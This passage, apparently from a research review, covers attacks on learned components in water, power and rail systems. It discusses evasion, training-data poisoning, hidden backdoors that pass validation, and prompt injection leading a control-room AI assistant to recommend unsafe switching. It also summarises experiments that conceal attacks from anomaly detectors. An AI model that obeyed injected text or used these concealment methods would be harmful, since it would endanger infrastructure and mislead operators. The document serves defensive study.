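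A learned component can fail without an attacker. A turbidity meter may get dirty, so that the model sets the dose from a wrong reading. The model can also drift, meaning that it loses accuracy as the process moves away from the data it learned from, perhaps because a new reservoir upstream has changed the river. An operator who sees cloudy water can't tell from the water whether the cause is drift, a dirty meter or an attacker. The difference matters because retraining on recent data is a normal response to drift, but if an attacker has falsified that data, retraining builds the falsification into the model.

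The Georgetown University workshop report *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes weaknesses in the AI that infrastructure companies deploy from the malicious use of AI against those companies. Attackers can use AI to write phishing messages or map a network, but these methods work equally well against a plant with no learned components.

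Attacks on the model itself depend largely on what the attacker already controls. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, among other things. In slides on the subject, Vassilev lists the capabilities as control over the training data, the model or the source code, and query access, the ability to send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

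### Live inputs

Evasion means changing a model's inputs during use so that its output is wrong. The attacker has to control a source of those inputs, such as a sensor, the network that carries its readings, or the scene in front of a camera. The model doesn't change, so its output normally recovers once the false inputs stop.

A PLC with a fixed formula also gives the wrong dose if the turbidity reading is false, but engineers can predict the size of the error. If the formula makes the dose proportional to turbidity, a reading that is 10% too high produces a dose that is 10% too high. With a learned model, the same false reading might change the dose by 2% or 40%, depending on the other inputs, and engineers would have to test the model to find out. The model could also be safer than the formula if it relies partly on temperature, acidity and conductivity and the attacker controls only the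 turbidity meter.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, takes a stricter view of neural networks trained by gradient descent, a method that reduces a model's errors in many small steps. It warns that an attacker who can influence what such a network classifies can force arbitrary mistakes, and it regards this as a vulnerability in the algorithm rather than in any one product. But it adds that the kind or amount of access an attacker needs isn't always clear, and the weakest-link argument depends on how difficult the attack is. The warning doesn't cover the random forests and nearest-neighbour methods that K-water uses, because they aren't neural networks, but that doesn't show they are safe.

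Query access can make evasion easier. *SoK*, a review from Australia's science agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes how an attacker can query a model systematically and use the outputs to build a working copy. The attacker can then practise on the copy without touching the plant. A dosing model on an isolated network is hard to query this way, but one that a vendor offers as an online service may not be.

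### Training data

Poisoning means changing training data so that the resulting model is wrong. The attacker needs access to the data archive, or to the readings on their way into it, before the utility or vendor trains the model. Poisoning has a longer-lasting effect than evasion because the model can give wrong outputs for true inputs until someone retrains it on clean data.

Attackers can also use poisoning to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Thapa and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor can pass standard validation if the test data don't contain the trigger.

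A dosing rule that an engineer wrote doesn't change when someone alters the archive. The nearest equivalent is the reference table of historical data that K-water's operators used to consult. An attacker could also have falsified that table, but people can read a table and may notice a dose that doesn't fit the entries around it.

A week of false readings makes up about 2% of a year's records, but it can be a much larger share of the records for a separate heavy-rainfall model, such as those at K-water's plants. If a river has only three weeks of heavy rain in a year, falsifying one of them affects a third of that model's records for the year. The model for rare conditions may therefore be the easiest to poison. Mistakes are also most likely to matter in heavy rain, when the right dose changes quickly.

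Evasion can also turn into poisoning. If nobody notices a false reading, it goes into the archive with the true ones, and the next version of the model learns from it.

### Model files and updates

An attacker who can replace a model can choose its output without having to craft deceptive inputs. To replace it, the attacker needs control of the model file at the plant, the channel that delivers updates, or the vendor's computers. The replacement can also contain a backdoor.

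Conventional programs have the same weakness, and attackers exploited it in 2026 when they changed the logic of controllers at US utilities. But an altered model is harder to inspect afterwards. Engineers can compare a suspect PLC program with a backup and read what the altered lines do. If they compare a model file with its backup, they may find thousands of changed numbers whose effect only testing can reveal. Such changes aren't suspicious in themselves, because every legitimate retraining also changes the numbers.

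Utilities may not know which models they have. According to Thapa and colleagues, tools for listing the models, data and software libraries in an AI system are still immature. CISA and its partners advise utilities to require vendors to explain how AI is embedded in their products and where the models run. They also want vendors to tell customers about any signs that a model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

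### Connections that feed or host the model

CISA and its partners warn that AI can open new internet-exposed paths into OT, and they note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need internet access to work. To use such a path, an attacker needs the same things as for any other remote connection, such as a stolen password, an unpatched flaw or a foothold at the vendor. Once on the network, an intruder can ignore the model and go straight to the controllers, so the model's output may not change.

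This weakness is not specific to machine learning. Crichton and colleagues compare it to the earlier spread of remote monitoring and control, which also gave attackers new ways in. They add that preparing for an AI system carries its own risk, because a utility that maps its networks to judge whether the system would be useful produces a document that attackers would want.

CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access to it. This works well for a load forecast or a vibration monitor, whose results go to a person. It works less well for a model that controls equipment. A dosing model in a vendor's cloud, for example, has to send its set points back to the plant. Changing such a model from advising to acting can therefore enlarge the attack surface even if the model stays the same. Running it on the premises avoids the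 return connection, and the agencies suggest asking vendors whether they can do this.

### Documents and messages

Prompt injection means planting text in something a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. An attacker needs to control only one source the model reads, such as a maintenance ticket, an email or a supplier's bulletin. The model may then give a wrong answer or, if it can operate other software, take a wrong action. False information in a document, such as a wrong pressure limit in a manual, can have a similar effect without any instruction.

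Conventional software has a related weakness, since a database can run text from a web form as a command. Programmers can largely prevent this by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text, which makes them much harder to separate. People can also fall for a forged bulletin, so this entry point fits the usual weakest-link argument most closely.

CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Because these models typically work in office networks, prompt injection would usually reach the plant through a person who acts on bad advice.

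### What the evidence covers

The evidence that attackers could exploit live inputs and training data comes mainly from experiments, mostly with testbeds, recorded data and simulators. For network connections, there have been real attacks on exposed controllers, but these are evidence about remote connections in general, not about ones added for AI. The risk of altered model files is inferred from altered controller programs. Prompt injection is a known weakness of language models, but its consequences in a control room are also largely inferred.

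Thapa and colleagues searched mainly for work published between January 2015 and January 2026, screened 250 records and kept 226. They assigned 65 sources to the question of how compromise enters and only 23 to how it spreads between systems, where they call the evidence "comparatively sparse". They caution that these counts measure how much the literature covers a topic, not how often incidents happen. Their review is about frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose systems such as language models. A small dosing model falls outside that definition, but poisoning and backdoors, which they describe as inherited from older machine learning, also apply to it.

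### One model in many plants

Operators at different plants have worked with different rivers and equipment, so a false reading that deceives one may look odd to another. But if a vendor sells the same model to many utilities, any flaw in the model is present at every one.

Suppose that 40 plants receive the same false reading, which has a 5% chance of deceiving any one operator. If the operators judge independently, two plants on average will dose wrongly, and the chance that ten or more do is about 1 in 50,000. If the plants instead run copies of one model, with a 5% chance that it responds wrongly to the reading, the average is still two plants, but there is a 5% chance that all 40 dose wrongly at once. Neighbouring utilities could not then help each other as they can when only one plant has trouble.

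Sharing also changes the attacker's costs. Let $D$ be the cost of working out how to mislead the model, $s$ the cost of carrying out the attack at one plant, and $n$ the number of plants attacked. The cost per plant is then

$$\frac{D}{n} + s$$

Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that an attack takes $D = 100$ units of effort to develop and another $s = 5$ to carry out at each plant. Attacking a single plant then takes 105 units, while attacking 40 takes 7.5 per plant. For evasion, $s$ can remain high because the attacker needs control of the sensors at every plant. For a corrupted update, $s$ could be close to zero because the vendor delivers the update to all customers.

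Thapa and colleagues make the same general point about utilities that rely on a common model, service or update channel, and accept that such dependence isn't entirely new. Identical controllers with the same default password had already given attackers a single way into dozens of American utilities. A shared model is a change mainly in comparison with the operators whose work it takes over, who are more independent of one another, though not fully, since they may have taken the same courses and follow similar procedures.

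Differences between plants also limit how far vendors can share a model. Crichton and colleagues report that small utilities often have older or custom-built systems, and that a model trained at one site may not work at another even if the machines are the same. Models trained separately for each plant will not all have the same flaws, although they may still share software and an update channel. But small utilities have the least money and data for a model of their own. The workshop report suggests that offering AI as a service could help them, but this would make shared flaws more likely.

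A compromise could also spread through the physical system. In their review, Thapa and colleagues give the example of a poisoned forecast that leads grid operators to schedule generation wrongly, after which protective relays trip one after another and the outage reaches other systems. Each step is plausible, but they present the sequence as a possible mechanism and don't estimate how likely it is.

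### A hypothetical case in a grid control room

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case at a transmission operator to show how entry and spread could combine. The company buys an AI assistant to help with incidents, maintenance planning and operating decisions. The assistant searches engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, suppliers' advisories and internal procedures.

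While the grid is under stress, an attacker compromises one of the assistant's sources or a model update. The assistant then recommends a switching or diagnostic step that is plausible but unsafe. The control room operator, who is short of time, tired of alerts and missing some information, accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. The step changes protection settings or assumptions about generation, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Other software then reuses the same wrong information, so the problem takes longer to contain.

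Thapa and colleagues use the case to argue that labels such as "prompt injection" and "poisoning" each describe only part of such an event. The case also illustrates how an operator can remain in place but no longer act as a check, because he relies on the assistant for the information he would need to reject its advice.

However, the scenario doesn't establish how easy such an attack would be. It would succeed only if the assistant retrieved the corrupted source at the right moment, its advice was dangerous without looking wrong, and the control room had no other way of catching the mistake. A separate power-flow calculation, which works out how current would redistribute after a switching action, might reveal an overload in advance. The attack would be much harder if operators routinely ran one that didn't depend on the assistant's data.

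### Unapproved AI at infrastructure companies

Utilities can protect only the entry points they know about. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow AI", the use of AI tools at work without the organisation's approval. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian organisations (ten in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications) and looked for recurring themes in the transcripts. Most of the interviewees were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and data teams.

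Only one organisation reported no unapproved use of AI tools, which it attributed to blocking them early. The others described unapproved use as common, and some interviewees estimated that as many as 80 or 90% of staff did it. People mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, summarise regulations, do research or get help with code. Nobody reported unapproved AI agents or any safety-critical use.

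Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identify three ways AI is used outside an organisation's controls. Staff paste company material into public AI services, suppliers switch on AI features in products the organisation has already approved, and technically skilled employees install models or build their own tools. Interviewees mentioned uploads of engineering drawings and spreadsheets. At one organisation, software that monitors for data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The participants described the known incidents as minor and unintentional.

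The study is good evidence that the practice is widespread in these organisations, but weaker evidence of how much of it there is, because the percentages are managers' guesses. The reported absence of AI agents is also uncertain. One interviewee said the organisation learned that staff had built their own document-search systems only when those staff wanted to share them. The researchers acknowledge that, by focusing on senior staff, they may have missed what happens on the front line.

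For an attacker, this use mostly adds points where information leaves the company. A leaked drawing doesn't give an attacker control of equipment, but it could make an attack easier, even at a plant with no learned components in its control system. CISA and its partners count network diagrams, logic diagrams and schematics among the OT data most worth protecting, because they stay useful to attackers for a long time. AI-written code or procedures could also introduce errors into the plant if nobody checks them, though the study documents no case where this affected water, power or communications.

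Interviewees gave reasons similar to those of the BT employees who wrote down their passwords. Staff had work to finish, and the approved tools were late, expensive or less capable. Several organisations avoided strict bans because they expected people to switch to their own phones, where the company would see nothing. Many offered an approved assistant instead, which reduced unapproved use but did not end it.

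## Attacks on learned systems tested in water treatment

Researchers who test attacks on learned components in water treatment often use recordings from one small plant, the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which store raw water, dose it with chemicals, filter it through a fine membrane, remove leftover chlorine with ultraviolet light, purify the water by reverse osmosis and distribute it. The plant treats five gallons (about 19 litres) a minute, and each stage has its own programmable logic controller (PLC).

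The plant has 25 sensors and 26 actuators. Its operators produced the recordings by running it continuously for eleven days and logging all 51 devices every second. They ran it normally for the first seven days and staged 36 attacks during the last four. Some attacks were meant to overflow or drain a tank, others to burst pipes or stop the filtration. About 12% of the readings from those four days were taken during an attack.

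In a typical attack, a level sensor reports that a full tank is nearly empty, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The controller runs an ordinary program written by an engineer. The learned component in these experiments is an anomaly detector, which checks the readings and should raise an alarm when something is wrong. The experiments therefore show how well a learned check withstands attack, which is only part of the weakest-link argument.

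### How a reconstruction-based detector works

A reconstruction-based detector learns from normal operation how a plant's readings relate to each other. It then predicts each reading and raises an alarm if the difference between the prediction and the reported value (the residual) exceeds a threshold.

As an invented example, suppose an open inlet valve raises the water in a tank by 1 cm a minute. At noon the level is 60 cm, and an attacker freezes the reported level there while the tank keeps filling. The detector predicts the level from the inflow, and its threshold is 3 cm.

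| Minutes after noon | Predicted level (cm) | Reported level (cm) | Residual (cm) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 62 | 60 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 64 | 60 | 4 | Yes |

A threshold of 1 cm would bring the alarm forward by two minutes, but ripples on the water might then set off false alarms. If the attacker could also make the flow meter report no inflow, an evasion attack would succeed, because the predicted level would stay at 60 cm and the alarm would never come. A poisoning attack would work through the training data instead. If the utility retrained the detector on days when the reported level had lagged slightly behind the inflow, the detector would treat the lag as normal.

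Real detectors predict all the readings at once, usually with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs and then rebuilds them. An autoencoder trained only on normal data rebuilds normal combinations of readings well and unusual ones badly. This suits utilities because they have plenty of normal data and few recorded attacks.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector that averages the squared residuals over all $n$ readings:

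$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a reported reading and $\hat{x}_i$ is the rebuilt one. The detector raises an alarm if the average of $\varepsilon$ over the last few time steps exceeds a threshold. Its designers set the threshold so that 99.5% of the errors in the training data fall below it. Because the formula averages over all readings, a large error in one of 80 sensors may not trigger an alarm.

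Such detectors miss many time steps under attack even when nobody is trying to evade them. Erba and colleagues found that the detector's recall, the share of these time steps it flags, was 60% on one water system and 68% on another. The detector also flagged about 1% of normal time steps, which would add up to about 14 minutes of false alarms a day.

### Concealing an attack from the detector

Erba and colleagues ran their experiments on water distribution rather than treatment. They used 43 readings from a simulated network and 82 from WADI, a physical testbed at the same university as SWaT. Their attacker had already disturbed the physical process and could alter the readings on their way from the PLCs to the SCADA system, where the detector runs. One version of the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and its thresholds. Another had recordings of normal operation but knew only that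 the detector used deep learning.

When the attacker controlled all the readings, recall fell as follows:

| System | No concealment | Old normal readings replayed | Attacker knows the detector | Attacker has only normal recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| WADI testbed | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |

Replaying old readings is the crudest method and works best here, but only if the attacker controls nearly all of the readings. In the simulated network, an attacker who replayed only some of them caused more alarms than one who concealed nothing, because the old levels didn't match the current flows. Replay began to help only when the attacker replayed 40 of the 43 readings. The physical links between sensors are therefore an obstacle to a careless attacker.

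Learned detectors are much less of an obstacle to a careful attacker. An attacker who knew the WADI detector could cut its recall to 12% by altering four of the 82 readings. One who didn't know the detector, and could see and alter only one PLC's readings, still reduced recall to 39% in the simulation and 45% on WADI. Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on the testbed. It caught four of five physical manipulations when they weren't concealed and none when they were, although the attacker in this test again controlled all the readings.

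Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, object that this assumes the attacker has too much access. They consider it more realistic that someone can tamper with a remote sensor but can't enter the protected network behind it. The controller and the detector then receive the same false reading, which has to cause harm through the controller while looking normal to the detector. An attacker who can send different readings to each avoids this conflict. The objection also applies to a 2019 study by Zizzo and others, which Kravchik and Shabtai credit with concealing most of the attacks in the SWaT recordings.

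*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) restricted the attacker in other ways. In its hardest setting, the attacker controlled two, five or seven of SWaT's flow meters and couldn't read any other sensor. The attacker also had no access to the detector, only to data similar to its training data. The false readings had to be consistent with the pipework; for example, a meter could not show more water than the meter upstream of it. The detector classified 97.2% of readings correctly before the attack, but afterwards it caught between 1% and 2% of the manipulated ones.

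The drop is striking, but the test was easier for the attacker than it sounds. The detector had been trained to recognise anomalies made by adding random noise to normal readings, not SWaT's staged attacks. The successful falsifications were also only about a tenth as large as those of an unrestricted attacker. Li and colleagues measured how often the detector caught the falsifications, how large they were and how long they took to compute. They did not measure whether the falsifications would have changed anything in the plant, and a false reading too small to affect the water is of little use to an attacker even if it goes undetected.

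The results also vary widely with the method. When Li and colleagues tried Erba and colleagues' autoencoder method on the same flow meters, the detector still caught 85% to 88% of the readings. Controlling more meters did not reliably help the attacker, because each added meter brought more physical limits to obey. The tests show that keeping a detector's design secret is weak protection, since an attacker can make substantial progress with recordings of normal operation.

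### Adversarial samples as training material

An adversarial sample is an input altered to make a model give the wrong output. Developers in other fields often add such samples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. Erba and colleagues thought this was impossible for detectors trained only on normal data, because the defender has no examples of attacks to alter.

Mustafa and colleagues got around this by training a different type of detector, which learns to sort readings into "normal" and "attack". They generated 112,480 adversarial samples from SWaT's attack recording, added them to the 410,400 rows of normal data, and trained three classifiers based on decision trees. They tested these on the original attack recording and reported accuracy of up to 95%.

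The figure is less impressive than it looks, because 88% of the rows in the test are normal. A program that labels every row normal would score 88%. The random forest did this and missed all 53,900 attack rows. The best classifier, which used gradient boosting, found 63% of the attack rows and raised no false alarms. A single decision tree found 31,973 attack rows in its best run and 46 in its worst. The paper also reports 100% recall for two of the classifiers, but this is their recall on normal rows.

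Mustafa and colleagues stress that the classifiers never trained directly on the attack data, but the adversarial samples used for training were altered versions of the same attacks. The test also does not include an attacker who adapts to the new detector. It therefore provides modest evidence that altered samples can substitute for missing attack data, but hardly any that training on them makes a detector harder to evade.

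### Slow changes to what counts as normal

Utilities need to retrain detectors because plants change. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a comparison of two recordings from the same testbed, where drift made a detector trained on the older recording useless. But regular retraining also gives an attacker a chance to gradually shift what the detector treats as normal.

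In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai tried to make an autoencoder miss ten of SWaT's attacks by gradually changing the data used to retrain it. They assumed the attacker controlled sensor readings and knew everything about the detector, including when the utility would retrain it. The only real restriction was that the utility retrained it only on data that had raised no alarm, so each change had to be small enough to go undetected.

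The detector largely resisted poisoning. The full-size attacks were too far from normal for poisoning to work, so Kravchik and Shabtai scaled them down. Four of the ten then succeeded, at between about a third and 70% of their original size. Adding two related sensors to the detector prevented the poisoning for three of these. The fourth needed no poisoning because its residual was below the threshold from the start, and halving the threshold stopped it.

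Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the plant's physics explains this. A detector that learns to accept a false tank level also gets worse at predicting ordinary levels and flows, and starts to raise alarms during normal operation. They also note that their model had few parameters, which left little room to change its response to one attack without affecting everything else.

At the end of 2020, with Battista Biggio as a third author, the same researchers published a less reassuring result. They simulated seven of the SWaT attacks by applying the same distortions to normal readings, since they didn't know the true readings during the original attacks. The simpler of their two poisoning methods succeeded with all seven when the detector examined very short sequences of readings, and with six when the sequences were longer. The number of poisoned sequences needed ranged from one to more than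 30, depending on the attack.

Two of the successful attacks involved the same tank and four signals for which the earlier study had reported complete resistance. The two studies represented the attacks differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a utility can't count on a couple of extra sensors to prevent poisoning.

Other defences did better. Lowering the threshold made poisoning slower or impossible, and on the SWaT data the threshold could drop to a quarter of the default without causing false alarms. A real plant with noisier sensors might not tolerate such a low threshold. Longer sequences also made most attacks harder, but reduced the detection score by 2% to 4%. On artificial signals, an attacker needed 62 poisoned sequences against two detectors with different sequence lengths used together, compared with eight and five against the individual detectors.

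Kravchik and colleagues also point out that a long campaign gives operators more chances to notice the attack, and that natural changes in the plant can undo the poisoning before it is complete.

### Contaminated archives

In both of these studies, an alarm kept a suspicious reading out of the training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens without this filter. A utility may build a detector from archived data where someone forgot to label an attack or recorded the wrong time for it. Attack readings then count as normal, whether by accident or on purpose.

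Ozbek and colleagues trained eleven detectors on SWaT data and contaminated the normal training data in three ways. They added randomly chosen attack readings, added the attack readings most similar to the average normal reading, or put random noise into some of the normal readings. The contamination equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. At one reading a second, 1% is about 46 minutes of attack data. They did not contaminate the data used for setting thresholds or for the final test.

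They scored the detectors by F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. The last column below is the clean score minus the largest loss that Ozbek and colleagues report.

| Detector | What it measures | Attacks missed, clean data | F1, clean data | F1, worst contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
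| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with neighbours | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detection | Angles to nearby training points | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one set of readings | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to similar training points | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
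| Principal component analysis | Error in rebuilding from a few linear patterns | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram-based score | Rarity of each value by itself | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance to groups of normal data | 39% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a reading by random splits | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robust centre | 32% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

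The four detectors that lost the most were among the five with the best clean scores. Adding 1% of random attack readings cut the nearest-neighbour score from 0.85 to 0.34 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.88 to 0.44. In the worst cases, three detectors scored 0.20 to 0.22, no better than a detector that raised an alarm on every reading. Such a detector would score 0.22 because about 12% of the test readings are attacks.

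Detectors that compare a reading with individual training points are vulnerable because a single attack reading among those points can make a similar attack look normal. The more stable detectors summarise the whole dataset, and a few bad readings barely change the summary, but these detectors are weaker even without contamination. The isolation forest performed no worse when its training data was contaminated, but it missed 42% of attack readings even when the data was clean. Ozbek and colleagues favour principal component analysis and the support vector machine as a compromise. Both also need little computation. Principal component analysis took 1.5 seconds to train, compared with about four minutes for the angle-based detector.

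The test probably exaggerates how badly the neighbour-based detectors fail. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the recording at random, so a test reading could come from the same attack as a training reading taken only a second earlier. A new type of attack would have no such near-copy in the archive. But an attacker could create one by rehearsing the attack, if the rehearsal were archived as normal operation.

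The test was lenient in other respects. Nobody designed the added readings to do the most damage, and a utility whose archive contains mislabelled attacks may well have set its thresholds from the same archive. The random noise did little harm, but Ozbek and colleagues tried only one strength of noise and don't claim that detectors resist false sensor data in general.

These results fit better with the earlier resistance to poisoning than they seem to. Poisoning is hard when the attacker's data must get past the detector before it can enter the training set. But if unlabelled attack data goes straight into the archive, the detector offers no protection at that stage. How a utility selects its training data may therefore matter as much as which detector it buys.

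### From detectors to controllers

Misleading a detector does no harm by itself. In the SWaT attacks, a false reading is enough to make an ordinary control program overflow a tank, and the detector only adds a chance that someone notices in time. A utility with a detector that has 60% recall is still better off than one with none, even if a skilled attacker can reduce its recall to 14%, unless operators check less carefully because they trust the detector.

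The tests also assume that the attacker can already feed the plant false sensor data. In the worked example of an attack on a dosing plant, that was the first step, and the attacker then had to get the bad dose past the operator or the model. The experiments measure only this second step. Someone who can already rewrite the traffic between the PLCs and the SCADA system may have simpler ways to cause damage, as the attackers who changed controller programs in 2026 did.

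None of these six studies tests an attack on a model that chooses a chemical dose or runs a pump, and their figures don't apply to such a model. A small change can reverse a detector's yes-or-no answer by moving the residual from just above the threshold to just below it. A dosing model produces a number, and a small change in that number may have no effect on the water. Some models, such as standard random forests and nearest-neighbour models, also average doses from their training records, so false inputs can't make them choose a dose higher than the highest on record.

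That limit offers only partial protection, because a dose that is right for a muddy river after a storm is far too high for clear water. An attacker would only need to make clear water look muddy. K-water's software checks the treated water afterwards and corrects the dose, so the attacker might have to falsify that measurement as well. The nearest-neighbour methods that K-water uses for dosing resemble one of the detectors that did worst on contaminated data, but this comparison doesn't show whether a few bad records would distort a dose as badly as they distorted an alarm.

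SWaT is also smaller than a real plant, and its attack recording dates from December 2015. The recording's seven days of normal operation include no change of season, whereas K-water trains its models on one to three years of data. A detector for a full-sized plant would have to accept a much wider range of conditions as normal, which could make attacks harder to detect.

Testing a learned controller would also require a working plant or a good simulator that responds to the model's choices, because a different dose would change the water and every later reading. By contrast, researchers can run any number of detectors on the same recording, because an alarm doesn't change what happened in the plant.

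## Attacks and failures tested in power and rail

Researchers can test a learned grid controller without risking a blackout, in simulators that respond to each of its actions, while tests of railway perception mostly use recorded images. Partly because of this difference, there are far more results on attacks against learned grid agents than against the cameras of driverless trains.

### Training an agent to run a simulated grid

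Suppose two lines carry power from a power station to a city. Each has a limit of 100 MW and carries 60 MW. If one fails, the other must carry 120 MW. An operator can redispatch by lowering the station's output by 20 MW and raising the output of another station on the far side of the city. The operator can also reconfigure the network by regrouping the connections inside a substation so that some of the current takes a third route with spare capacity. In the Learning to Run a Power Network simulations, each substation has two busbars (metal bars that join lines), and an agent can attach a line to either busbar or to neither.

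Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, describe the reward that such an agent learns from. For each five-minute step in which the grid keeps running, it is

$$r_t = C - (E_t + D_t)$$

where $E_t$ is the energy lost in the lines, $D_t$ is a cost that grows with the change in the power stations' output since the last step, and $C$ is a constant large enough to keep the reward positive. A blackout brings a reward of zero. The agent therefore gains most by keeping the grid running, and a little more by running it cheaply.

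During training, the agent runs the simulated grid many times. After each batch of runs, the algorithm makes the policy more likely to choose actions that led to a high total reward. The agent's preparation for an outage comes only from these runs.

### Line outages against competition winners

Pan and colleagues trained a second agent, the adversary, to lower the first agent's reward by disconnecting power lines. The adversary could disconnect a line only once every 50 steps (about four hours) and could choose from only about a sixth of the lines. The researchers also excluded lines whose loss would immediately black out the grid.

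Their main target was the KAIST agent, which had won one of the 2020 competitions. The grid had 36 substations and 59 lines, and each test lasted up to three simulated days. A score of 100 means ideal operation, and 0 is the score of an agent that does nothing on an undisturbed grid. The table gives average scores, with the average time before a blackout in brackets.

| Training of the KAIST agent | No added outages | Random outages | Learned adversary |
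|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.2 (61.5 h) | −72.1 (5.4 h) | −76.5 (3.8 h) |
| Further training with random outages | 42.2 (62.2 h) | −60.2 (8.5 h) | −85.7 (2.0 h) |
| Further training against the adversary | 56.3 (72 h) | −24.1 (25.7 h) | −39.0 (27.8 h) |

Adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it learns, helped a great deal. The retrained agent survived all three days when there were no added outages. Against the adversary, it lasted about seven times as long as the standard agent but still lost the grid after little more than a day. Training with random outages made the agent no safer against the adversary.

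An attacker doesn't need an agent's code to attack it. Pan and colleagues trained an adversary against the KAIST agent and then used it on the Nanyang agent, which had come third in the same competition. The Nanyang agent's average survival fell from 451 steps to 98. It still scored better under this adversary than the KAIST agent, which had done much better on an undisturbed grid. Competition scores are therefore a poor guide to which agent copes better with an attack.

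However, these tests are weaker evidence for the weakest-link argument than they appear. The simulated lines were actually disconnected, and the agent received correct information about the outages. An attacker who can disconnect transmission lines at will has already got past the most important defences, and could also harm a grid that people run by hand. Pan and colleagues did not test human operators or a conventional program on the same outages, so the results can't show that the learned agent is easier to defeat than what it would replace.

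The random outages are arguably the more worrying result. They cut the standard agent's operating time from more than 60 hours to about five, even though no one chose the lines strategically. Storms and equipment faults also disconnect lines, and grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single one.

### False readings on a 14-bus grid

An evasion attack changes only the agent's inputs, not the grid itself. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested this on a small standard grid with 14 buses, or connection points, in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. They distinguish robustness, the ability to keep performing well under disturbance, from resilience, the ability to recover after performance drops.

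The researchers tested a ready-made agent supplied with the simulator. They disturbed its readings of generation, load and line flow in three ways and averaged the results over 35 runs of up to 28 simulated days. The third column gives the agent's total reward and survival time as a share of what it achieved with undisturbed readings.

| Disturbance | What it changes | Reward and survival | Actions changed per 1,000 steps |
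|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance per step | One reading per fault, for 30 minutes on average | Above 90% | 6 |
| Random faults, one every step | The same, so about six readings are wrong at a time | Partly below 90% | 34 |
| Calculated small errors | All readings at every step, by up to 10% | Above 90% | 2 |
| Learned attacker | Selected readings at selected moments | Below 30% | 53 |

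The learned attacker cut the agent's survival by more than two thirds by changing only about 5% of its actions. Faulty meters changed up to 3% of its actions and did little harm, so which actions go wrong, and when, seems to matter a lot.

The learned attacker also had more freedom than the one that made small errors everywhere, because it could replace a reading with zero or a very large number. Tjhay and colleagues intended their deliberate attacks to go unnoticed by human experts, but a simple plausibility check would probably catch many of these values. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage would remain if the attacker had to keep every reading within 10% of its true value. Until someone tests that, the 30% figure is better evidence for checking inputs than for a hidden weakness that no check could catch.

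The results on resilience are mixed. In one run, the grid returned to the state it would have had without the attack about 20 steps (100 minutes) after a large deviation, but took 200 steps (nearly 17 hours) after a smaller one. On average, the agent took 1,057 steps (between three and four days) to restore the grid's state under the learned attacker, compared with about 290 to 340 steps under random faults. Such a slow recovery is of limited use to a control room, and it is possible only if the grid hasn't failed in the meantime.

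Tjhay and colleagues designed their tests for an assistant that recommends actions to a human dispatcher, who can accept the advice, ask for an explanation or run a separate simulation. But the agent acted alone in the experiment, so the results represent a dispatcher who accepts every recommendation. A dispatcher who rejected some of the bad advice would do better.

### Voltage control

In local distribution networks, solar panels raise the voltage on sunny afternoons and evening demand lowers it. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained an agent to keep every point of a simulated 123-bus network within 5% of its nominal voltage. Once an hour, the agent adjusts solar inverters, batteries, capacitors and transformer taps (switches that change a transformer's ratio).

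The attacker knows everything about the agent and can falsify its voltage readings by up to 10% of the nominal value. Chung and Zhang compared an attack calculated in one step with a stronger one refined over 20 steps. Over 50 simulated days, they counted how often a point in the network left the permitted range:

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
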